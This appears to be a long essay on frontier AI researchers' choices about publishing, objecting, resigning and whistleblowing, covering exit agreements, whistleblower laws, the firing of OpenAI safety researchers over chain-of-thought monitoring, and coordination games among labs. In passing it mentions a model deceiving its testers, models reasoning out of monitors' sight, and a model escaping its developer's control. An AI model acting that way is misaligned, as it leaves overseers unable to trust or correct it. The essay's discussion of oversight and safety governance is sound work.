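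Staged release also depends on the developer keeping control of the model during the early stages. In 2022 Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through its own service. Somebody leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Partners who test a model early may hesitate to criticise it, in case they lose access to the next one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access.

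### What an unpublished paper costs its author

Researchers seldom get credit for papers they don't publish. An accepted conference paper improves a young researcher's chance of a job at a large technology company, and a doctoral student usually needs several papers to graduate. If she withholds one because it is dangerous, her examiners see only that she has one paper fewer. Since 2020 some conferences have asked authors to discuss the harm their work might do, but authors are asked when they submit a paper, after the work is finished and when they badly want it accepted.

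A researcher who waits to publish may also lose the credit for being first. Joliot worried about this in 1939, though he was already a Nobel laureate.

The curse becomes much stronger if researchers count these rewards. Suppose each of the five researchers in the earlier example unconsciously adds 1 to the value of publishing because it would help her career. Each now has an even chance of releasing the harmful paper, and the chance that at least one does rises from 58% to 97%.

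Szilard had evidently heard younger physicists at Columbia complain about giving up publication, because he told a government committee that a physicist "who has not yet made a name for himself" shouldn't have to do so without compensation. He suggested supplementing the physicist's salary from a special fund, but the committee did nothing about it. Breit's promise to print the original dates was cheaper and protected claims to priority, but it couldn't help a student who needed a job in 1941.

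A university could let examiners read a withheld chapter of an AI thesis in private, and a journal could record the date of an AI paper without printing it. But someone would have to judge which work qualifies, or a student with weak results might claim they were too dangerous to show anyone.

### When companies stopped publishing

Frontier companies also restrict what their researchers publish for commercial reasons. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design its competitors later built their businesses on. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's head of AI research told staff that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to the Washington Post.

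The next month OpenAI described GPT-4 in a long technical report that left out the model's size, training data and training method. The report gave two reasons, competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

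Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules further. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers there, that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required authors to convince several colleagues before publishing. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. Some had left over being unable to publish, which one of them called a career killer.

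Other evidence also suggests that AI companies are becoming less open. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100 for openness about their models, down from 58 in 2024. The index changed some of its questions and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall. Akcigit and colleagues' finding that academics publish less after moving to industry fits this pattern, as does AI Impacts' trouble reaching frontier researchers through conference papers.

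A worried researcher might welcome commercial secrecy because it can slow the spread of a dangerous method. If Ines's employer keeps her method secret to protect its profits, rivals are delayed just as long as if the company had acted from conscience. But secrecy doesn't contain the method if the company best able to use it is the one keeping the secret. Her employer can spend the money the method saves on training a stronger model, and may do so sooner to exploit its lead before anyone catches up.

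Secrecy meant to prevent harm is easy to confuse with secrecy meant to protect a competitive advantage. Bostrom's list of information hazards includes the risk that a competitor will obtain a firm's intellectual property, so a company can call a paper an information hazard when publishing it would threaten only the company's market share. Szilard encountered a similar ambiguity in January 1939, when he learned the contents of a telegram that a secretary at Columbia had opened by mistake, which read "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET." He assumed that Joliot was guarding his results until he could publish them, as scientists had always done, which wasn't the kind of secrecy Szilard wanted.

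One way to tell whether a company is delaying a paper out of caution or to protect its lead is to see whether it also limits its own use of the discovery. A cautious company keeps the method out of its own models until it has tested the danger, while a company that puts the method into next month's product but holds the paper for six months is protecting its lead.

Another sign is how the company handles results that would help others judge the danger. A cautious company would hide the method and publish the failed safety test. It could also say how fast its models are improving without explaining how it improves them, as OpenAI did to some extent in 2026 when it announced it was training a much stronger model. A company concerned only with its market position may prefer to hide the failed test too. One DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that the company had blocked a paper that made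 its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than a rival's. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company regularly publishes work on security flaws.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

The best-known dispute over a company's review of its own researchers' work took place in 2020, before the recent turn to secrecy. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from collections of text too big for anyone to check, and write so fluently that people believe the models understand what they write. Google was already using a language model in its search engine.

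In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google authors. She asked who had criticised it and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google wouldn't meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she hadn't resigned and that the company fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, answered that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Reuters then reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year, and that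 managers had asked researchers on at least three papers not to show Google's technology in a bad light.

Dean may have been right that the paper left out relevant research. Authors often do, and referees ask them to add it. The paper threatened Google's reputation, but nobody could have misused it to attack anyone. It contained no code or new technique, and most of it drew on work that other people had already published, so it offered almost nothing to an attacker under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework.

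The paper wasn't about extinction, and many people who fear an AI catastrophe would have considered its concerns much less important than their own. But a Google researcher who found signs that a model was deceiving its testers would have had to submit her paper to a similar review, and her managers would have had at least as much reason to dislike it.

*Stochastic Parrots* passed the conference's peer review and appeared in March 2021. Bender and one of her students worked at the University of Washington, so Google couldn't have stopped them from publishing it. The paper lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

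## Staying, objecting or leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain to the people in charge, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and gives them more reason to complain. Timnit Gebru combined exit and voice in 2020 when she told Google that she would agree on a date to leave if it didn't meet her conditions.

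### Why a threat to leave can strengthen an objection

Hirschman thought managers listen more closely to critics who might leave. Suppose a researcher, Ines, wants her company to delay a release by two weeks. The delay would cost $8 million, and losing her would cost $20 million. Her managers think there is a 60% chance that she will quit if they refuse and a 10% chance if they agree. Refusing raises the chance of losing her by 50 percentage points, which adds an expected cost of $10 million, so the delay is cheaper.

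If they doubt that she would give up her shares, they may think there is only a 20% chance that she will quit if they refuse. The expected cost of refusing then falls to $2 million, and they release the model on time. Her threat also fails if they think she will leave whatever they decide, or if they would be glad to see her go. The last of these may be why Gebru's conditions were not met.

A threat to quit is much stronger when hundreds of people make it together. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Many said they would follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Three directors who had focused on the safety of AGI lost their seats, Fortune (2024) reported. Most of the employees supported Altman, and they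 also had a lucrative share sale to protect. They showed that they could overrule a board, but they did it to reinstate a chief executive, not to slow AI development.

Leaving can also weaken the complaints of those who stay. Hirschman's example was a school system in which the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools. The public schools then lose the parents who would have fought hardest to improve them. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Around half of its safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), so those who stayed had fewer colleagues to support their objections.

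Hirschman pointed out that people can't easily escape an organisation that affects everyone. A driver who dislikes one make of car can buy another and forget about the first, but Ines will have to live with her company's models whether or not she works there. That gives her a reason to keep objecting after she leaves. It could also keep her from leaving, because the worse the company behaves, the more she may fear what it would do without her.

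### The case for staying

Insiders see a model before the public does and know who can delay its release. In the summer of 2026, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wanted AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. He posted a link to a proposal in an internal channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. Few outsiders could have reached the chief scientist so easily.

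Employees may also have more influence than their rank suggests. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that companies respond to criticism partly because many people inside them want to do the right thing. Executives also fear that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit good people. If everyone who worries about AI left, their least worried colleagues would be the ones judging the next model.

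But a company can listen politely to its critics and carry on as before. James Thomson, who worked in Lyndon Johnson's White House, described the same pattern in government in a 1968 article about how the United States got into the Vietnam War, which Hirschman drew on. Some officials with doubts kept quiet about one decision to keep their influence over the next, which Thomson called the effectiveness trap. Others objected so regularly that their colleagues came to expect it. Thomson recalled that Johnson greeted one doubter at a meeting as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The objectors felt they had done their duty and their colleagues felt they had heard both sides, while the bombing continued.

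OpenAI says that its debates about safety happen every day and are "often spirited and highly critical", but that doesn't show how often the critics win. Ines could ask herself which decisions she has changed. If she can't name one after two years, she may be helping her managers feel careful without making them more careful. A safety researcher who has delayed a dangerous release has a much better reason to stay.

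### The case for leaving

Bernard Williams argued that people shouldn't have to give up their deepest commitments because of what others will do. This argument from integrity gives a worried researcher one reason to resign. If she resigns, she may also be able to warn the public more freely, and her employer loses her skill.

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years working on methods for training models, first at OpenAI. He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He thought its safety work was sincere, but he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

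Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was afraid that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He also thought that people at Anthropic sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pressing ahead. His resignation was therefore a warning about where the race was heading rather than a disclosure of wrongdoing.

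Giving up money to issue a warning is good evidence that a person believes it, but weaker evidence that the warning is right, since people make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Researchers' inside knowledge also goes out of date quickly after they leave. Coxon could describe Anthropic's models as they were in September, but a year later he would know little more about its newest ones than any other reader of the news.

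If researchers move to a rival, the industry doesn't lose their skill. Jan Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, both left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, and Coxon also made that move before he gave up on both companies. The replaceability argument applies even to researchers who leave frontier AI entirely. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in July 2026, said in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down more on their own. But he also asked how soon a company that saw no need to slow down would take their place if both stopped.

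The two cases don't apply equally to everyone. A safety researcher's daily work may reduce the danger, while a capabilities researcher's increases it. To justify staying, a capabilities researcher who fears her work would need enough influence over the company to make up for that increase, and few employees have so much. In his 2026 letter, Bengio advised people who put safety first to leave frontier companies, whichever kind of work they did. That seems about right for someone in Coxon's job, but too broad in also covering someone whose tests have stopped a release.

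Coxon urged other researchers to consider taking "this moment to call for different conditions", according to The National, but he didn't tell everyone to resign. His resignation made that easier, because when one person leaves and says why, colleagues who stay can agree in public without having to speak first. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that "Jacob took the group chat public". Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks then backed him under their own names while keeping their jobs.

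### What makes leaving expensive

Researchers usually forfeit unvested shares when they resign, and companies often grant new shares before the old ones have vested, so a researcher may always have shares to lose by leaving. She can sincerely plan to speak up after the next vesting date, and then postpone it each time that date arrives.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no equity in the company, because employees there have to stay for six months before any stock vests. The headline on Mills's article said that he "gave up his equity", yet in November Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. The pledge presumably concerned his shares in OpenAI, which he still owned.

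He told Mills, truthfully, that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but at the time he could still gain from a rise in OpenAI's valuation. Mills contrasted him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested.

A confidentiality agreement protects trade secrets, but it also limits what a worried researcher can say. She may be free to tell the public that she is frightened but not to describe the experiment that frightened her, so listeners can't check her evidence. A non-disparagement agreement stops her from criticising the company at all, even using information that is already public.

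Many AI researchers in the United States depend on an employer for their right to live there. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. An American colleague who resigns can take a year to decide what to do next, while the visa holder may have to choose quickly between joining another AI company and moving her family abroad.

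She would also lose her colleagues and her access to computing power. Even inside OpenAI, Leike said his safety team was "struggling for compute", according to Transformer, although the company had promised the team 20% of its computing power. He solved part of the problem by joining another company that had plenty, but a researcher who thinks all frontier companies are reckless can't do that.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

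Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, they could lose their vested shares, which most people would regard as pay they had already earned.

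Kokotajlo refused. He later said that the shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox. The next day Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity.

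Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the company had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo could therefore keep the money he had been prepared to lose. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said the former employees who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

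The threat of losing their shares could keep former employees quiet even if OpenAI never took any. Before May 2024, an outsider who noticed that few of them criticised the company might have concluded that they had few complaints. The agreement made that conclusion unreliable, and its secrecy clause kept outsiders from knowing this. Nobody has published how many people signed.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking any law. They also wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in NBC Los Angeles'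 *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

They asked companies to make four promises:

- Not to ban criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
- To create an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- To let employees discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

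The last promise is the hardest for a company to make. Ines might publish details of a danger she sincerely believes her managers ignored, and rivals could then copy a method she had wanted to contain. An independent organisation that could read secret evidence without publishing it would avoid much of this problem. The signatories wanted public disclosure mainly as a last resort while no such organisation existed.

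### What whistleblower laws protect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for such cases. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing a protected employee for reporting either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

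The employee can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or a colleague with the power to investigate. Larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If she goes to court and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ines works on training methods, so she probably wouldn't qualify, although she may know more about a new danger than the safety team does. The act leaves out contractors and doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. An older California law protects employees generally, but mainly when they report illegal conduct.

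A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. No employment agreement could waive their rights.

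In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current employees. People may go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, or if the authorities fail to act on a report in time. The European Commission's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports. But the directive protects only reports about breaches of law, and a researcher in San Francisco might find it hard to enforce European rights against a Californian employer.

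These laws do little for a person who thinks lawful work is too dangerous. Coxon had not seen Anthropic cut corners, and "the whole industry is moving too fast" is too general a danger for a regulator to investigate. A court can give a dismissed employee her job back or award her money, but it can't compensate someone who resigns because her company is doing what it told the public it would do.

### Researchers leave for different reasons

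Newspapers tend to group resignations together. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, listed Coxon with nine other scientists who had left and given warnings about matters ranging from safety to commercial pressure. Some people who resign fear a catastrophe, while others object to weapons, surveillance or advertising. A person can have all of these concerns, but the remedies differ. A contract might settle a dispute about weapons, but no single customer's contract would slow the race Coxon fears.

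Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, and he asked to go home. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that security officers had a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that the main charges were false. They let him leave on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland.

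Rotblat asked other scientists why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and that the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. Rotblat had joined for a reason he could check, and he left when the facts changed.

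Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a fast program for recognising objects in pictures. In February 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he had loved the work but had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. He had already released his code, so others could keep building on it. That April, Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues published YOLOv4, a faster and more accurate version.

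Turner's dispute was also about military use. He had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind for more than two years when Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that, he said, lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV, more than 250 employees had supported his petition, and he had sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replies that those commitments don't bind the company. He also fears uncontrolled AI, but he gave the Pentagon deal as his reason for leaving.

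Mrinank Sharma led research on safeguards at Anthropic until February 2026. In his resignation letter he warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He went on to pursue poetry. The same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because she feared its advertising plans could lead ChatGPT to manipulate its users. Her departure isn't evidence that researchers fear extinction from AI, and Sharma's letter is too vague to be strong evidence either way.

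| Researcher | Main reason | Known cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Rotblat, 1944 | Germany had given up its bomb | Suspicion of spying, enforced silence about his reasons | The bomb project continued; he helped found the Pugwash disarmament conferences and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them |
| Joseph Redmon, 2020 | Military use and privacy | A field he loved | Others published a better version of YOLO within about two months |
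| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | OpenAI's lack of responsibility | Risked about $1.7 million in shares | OpenAI dropped its exit terms after press reports |
| Jan Leike, 2024 | OpenAI put products before safety | His team and its work | OpenAI closed the team; he joined Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma, 2026 | Not stated clearly | Not public | Wide press coverage |
| Alex Turner, 2026 | Google's Pentagon deal | Not public | Google repeated its existing commitments |
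| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | The race to self-improving AI | All his Anthropic shares, which had not vested | Worldwide attention; colleagues backed him in public |

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The firings became public a week later. All three had helped write a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. People can read those notes to see what a model is planning, but the three feared that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

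Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the records. Greenblatt had drafted the proposal on readable reasoning that Balesni shared in the summer. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from what he sent.

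On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called them to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

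OpenAI said on 9 October that the three fired researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details.

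The researchers deny that they leaked anything, and Greenblatt denies that he gave The Information any confidential material. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni believed that they had been "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

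The Wall Street Journal's later reporting supports parts of both accounts. OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, and a company investigating a leak has good reason to worry about messages that delete themselves. But the reasons the three say they heard don't fit together well. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and had reported it straight away when she once opened the email by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't a problem.

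Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts. Balesni has said he hopes it was only a bad investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Or OpenAI may have found something serious that it won't disclose. The messages that might have cleared the researchers or proved a leak have been deleted. The public evidence shows that the researchers used an unapproved channel, but not that they gave away a secret.

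California's law might protect the warnings the three gave their managers, if those warnings described a specific danger. It would probably not protect their conversations with Greenblatt or METR, because outside auditors aren't on the list of people an employee may report to. That is a serious gap when companies invite auditors in and need employees to answer honestly.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible whatever OpenAI's motive was, because employees know that three critics lost their jobs and don't know exactly which rule they broke. OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press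 Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

### What departures and internal pressure have changed

The clearest success was the end of OpenAI's exit terms, which the company had used for years and abandoned within a week of Piper's first article. Kokotajlo's refusal alone hadn't been enough, since OpenAI kept the terms for more than a month after he left. The change also took leaked documents, a journalist and angry employees. The affair probably influenced Grassley's bill too, since he questioned OpenAI about its agreements in August 2024 and introduced the bill nine months later.

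Employees have also won concessions that didn't last. In 2018 more than 4,000 people at Google signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and by the summer of 2026 it had signed the deal that made Turner leave. His petition had far fewer signatures, which may be one reason it failed.

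Leike's departure seems to have turned out worse for OpenAI's safety work, at least in the short run. OpenAI closed the team he had led with Ilya Sutskever, who left at the same time, and moved its remaining members into other groups. According to Fortune, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. Some of this might have happened even if Leike had stayed, since he had been losing arguments about the company's priorities for some time.

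Coxon's effect is harder to judge. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Altman quickly agreed. Six AI workers told The Irish Times that some employees were urging executives to pause. Others had formed a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

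But opinion inside the companies had begun to shift before Coxon spoke. A day earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that the world was unprepared and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast," according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Nolan reported that the companies had taken earlier steps to pause training partly in response to the July letter from employees. The attack on Hugging Face would have given them a reason to pause even without the letter. Coxon may have hurried executives towards something they were already considering.

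People have also credited Coxon with delaying OpenAI's share listing. Altman said going public in 2026 would be inadvisable and cited growing worries about safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) left open whether Coxon had caused the delay or only prompted OpenAI to announce one it had already planned. The second explanation looks more likely, because Nolan reported the day after Coxon's post that OpenAI's timetable was slipping into the following year. Anthropic, the company Coxon left, went public in November.

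People who had stayed in their jobs contributed to Coxon's resignation. He told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on Hugging Face was "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" for him, and METR had relied on Korbak's help inside OpenAI. Anthropic also came under public and internal pressure over its draft for a federal AI law. Wiblin and others objected that the draft would make it very hard to stop a dangerous training run, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the section that overrides state laws. Wiblin urged employees to keep up the pressure, because the changes Anthropic had described still wouldn't let states halt a model's training themselves.

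Researchers may not keep this influence for long. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) reports that tech workers have lost much of the leverage they had a few years ago, especially because of AI. Frontier researchers still have more leverage because so few people can do their work. If AI systems learn to do most of it, losing Ines might cost her company $5 million instead of $20 million. Her managers would then refuse the $8 million delay even if they were certain she would quit.

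## Rules and agreements that would let researchers hold back

An employee who wins a two-week delay may only give a rival company a two-week lead. Managers who share her fears face much the same problem, because they expect to lose customers, investors and staff if they slow down alone. A whole field can therefore continue even though most of its members would rather not. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps show what kind of agreement could change that.

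### Two games

In both games in the table, each of two companies chooses whether to build a more powerful model or hold back. The scores are illustrative and show how much a company likes each outcome.

| Outcome for the company | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It builds while its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both build | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while its rival builds | 0 | 0 |

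In the prisoner's dilemma, each company scores higher by building, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. Both therefore build and get 1, although both would get 3 if they held back. The assurance game swaps only the top two scores, so each company does best when both hold back, but holding back alone is still the worst outcome.

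Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 4p on average and building is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better if p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3p on average and building is worth 1 + 3p, so building is always worth 1 more, however much the companies trust each other.

Companies in an assurance game mainly need good reasons to believe one another, such as inspections or published figures. In a prisoner's dilemma they also need a penalty. A fine worth 2 points for building would make holding back better than building by 1 point, whatever the rival did.

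Trust gets harder as the number of companies grows. If a company is 90% sure that each of five rivals will hold back, and the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 59%. With ten rivals, it is 35%.

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how dangerous the companies think AI is. Journalists often call it one, as Axios did in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose a company in a prisoner's dilemma comes to believe that building carries a 10% risk of disaster, whoever does it, and scores a disaster at −10. Building alone, normally worth 4, is now worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, less than the 3 it would get from joint restraint. The company is now in an assurance game, where it prefers to hold back if its rival does too, but it would need to be about 70% sure that its rival will.

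A rival that sees no danger still faces a prisoner's dilemma and will build whatever the other company does. Once the alarmed company knows this, it does better to build too. Disagreements about the danger, like the one between Bengio and LeCun, can therefore prevent restraint even if everyone is honest and keeps their promises.

Outsiders can't easily tell which game a real company is in. In both games it prefers joint restraint to a race, so it can sincerely sign a statement in favour of slowing down. The games differ in whether the company would race ahead even if it were sure that the others would hold back.

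Researchers face both games too. Withholding a risky result is a prisoner's dilemma, because if half a field holds back, whoever publishes the result gets the credit. Criticising an employer in public is closer to an assurance game, since many people would do it if they knew enough colleagues would join them.

### Biologists who stopped

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed that joining genes from different species was fairly easy, and many other laboratories could soon have done similar experiments.

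In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. The signatories were themselves well placed to do these experiments.

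The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were scientists, with some lawyers and journalists. They agreed that a few experiments should not be done, but that most of the work could restart under precautions that matched its estimated danger, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued rules for the scientists it paid. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

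Berg later recalled that researchers had observed the pause everywhere. It helped that the people who proposed it had the most to gain from going ahead, since everyone else could then trust them not to exploit it. The pause was also short, and it specified exactly which experiments it covered. Almost nobody was making money from the technique yet. Boyer didn't co-found Genentech, the company that turned it into a business, until 1976.

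Asilomar had its faults. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and most of the people judging the danger wanted to do the research. Watson later regretted signing the letter because he thought the risks were exaggerated. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg concluded from Asilomar that publicly funded scientists should agree on rules early, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate a field.

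A more recent case is mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

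Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her work towards a mirror cell, and in December 2024 she and 37 colleagues warned of the danger in *Science*. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try to make one and funders not to pay for it, but didn't object to work on single mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. They therefore gave up a research goal but kept much of its practical value. It's too early to know whether others will hold back too when making a mirror bacterium becomes easy.

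| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Mostly research grants | Mostly research grants | Hundreds of billions of dollars in investment |
| Who could go ahead | A modest number of specialised laboratories | Nobody yet | A few companies, with others close behind |
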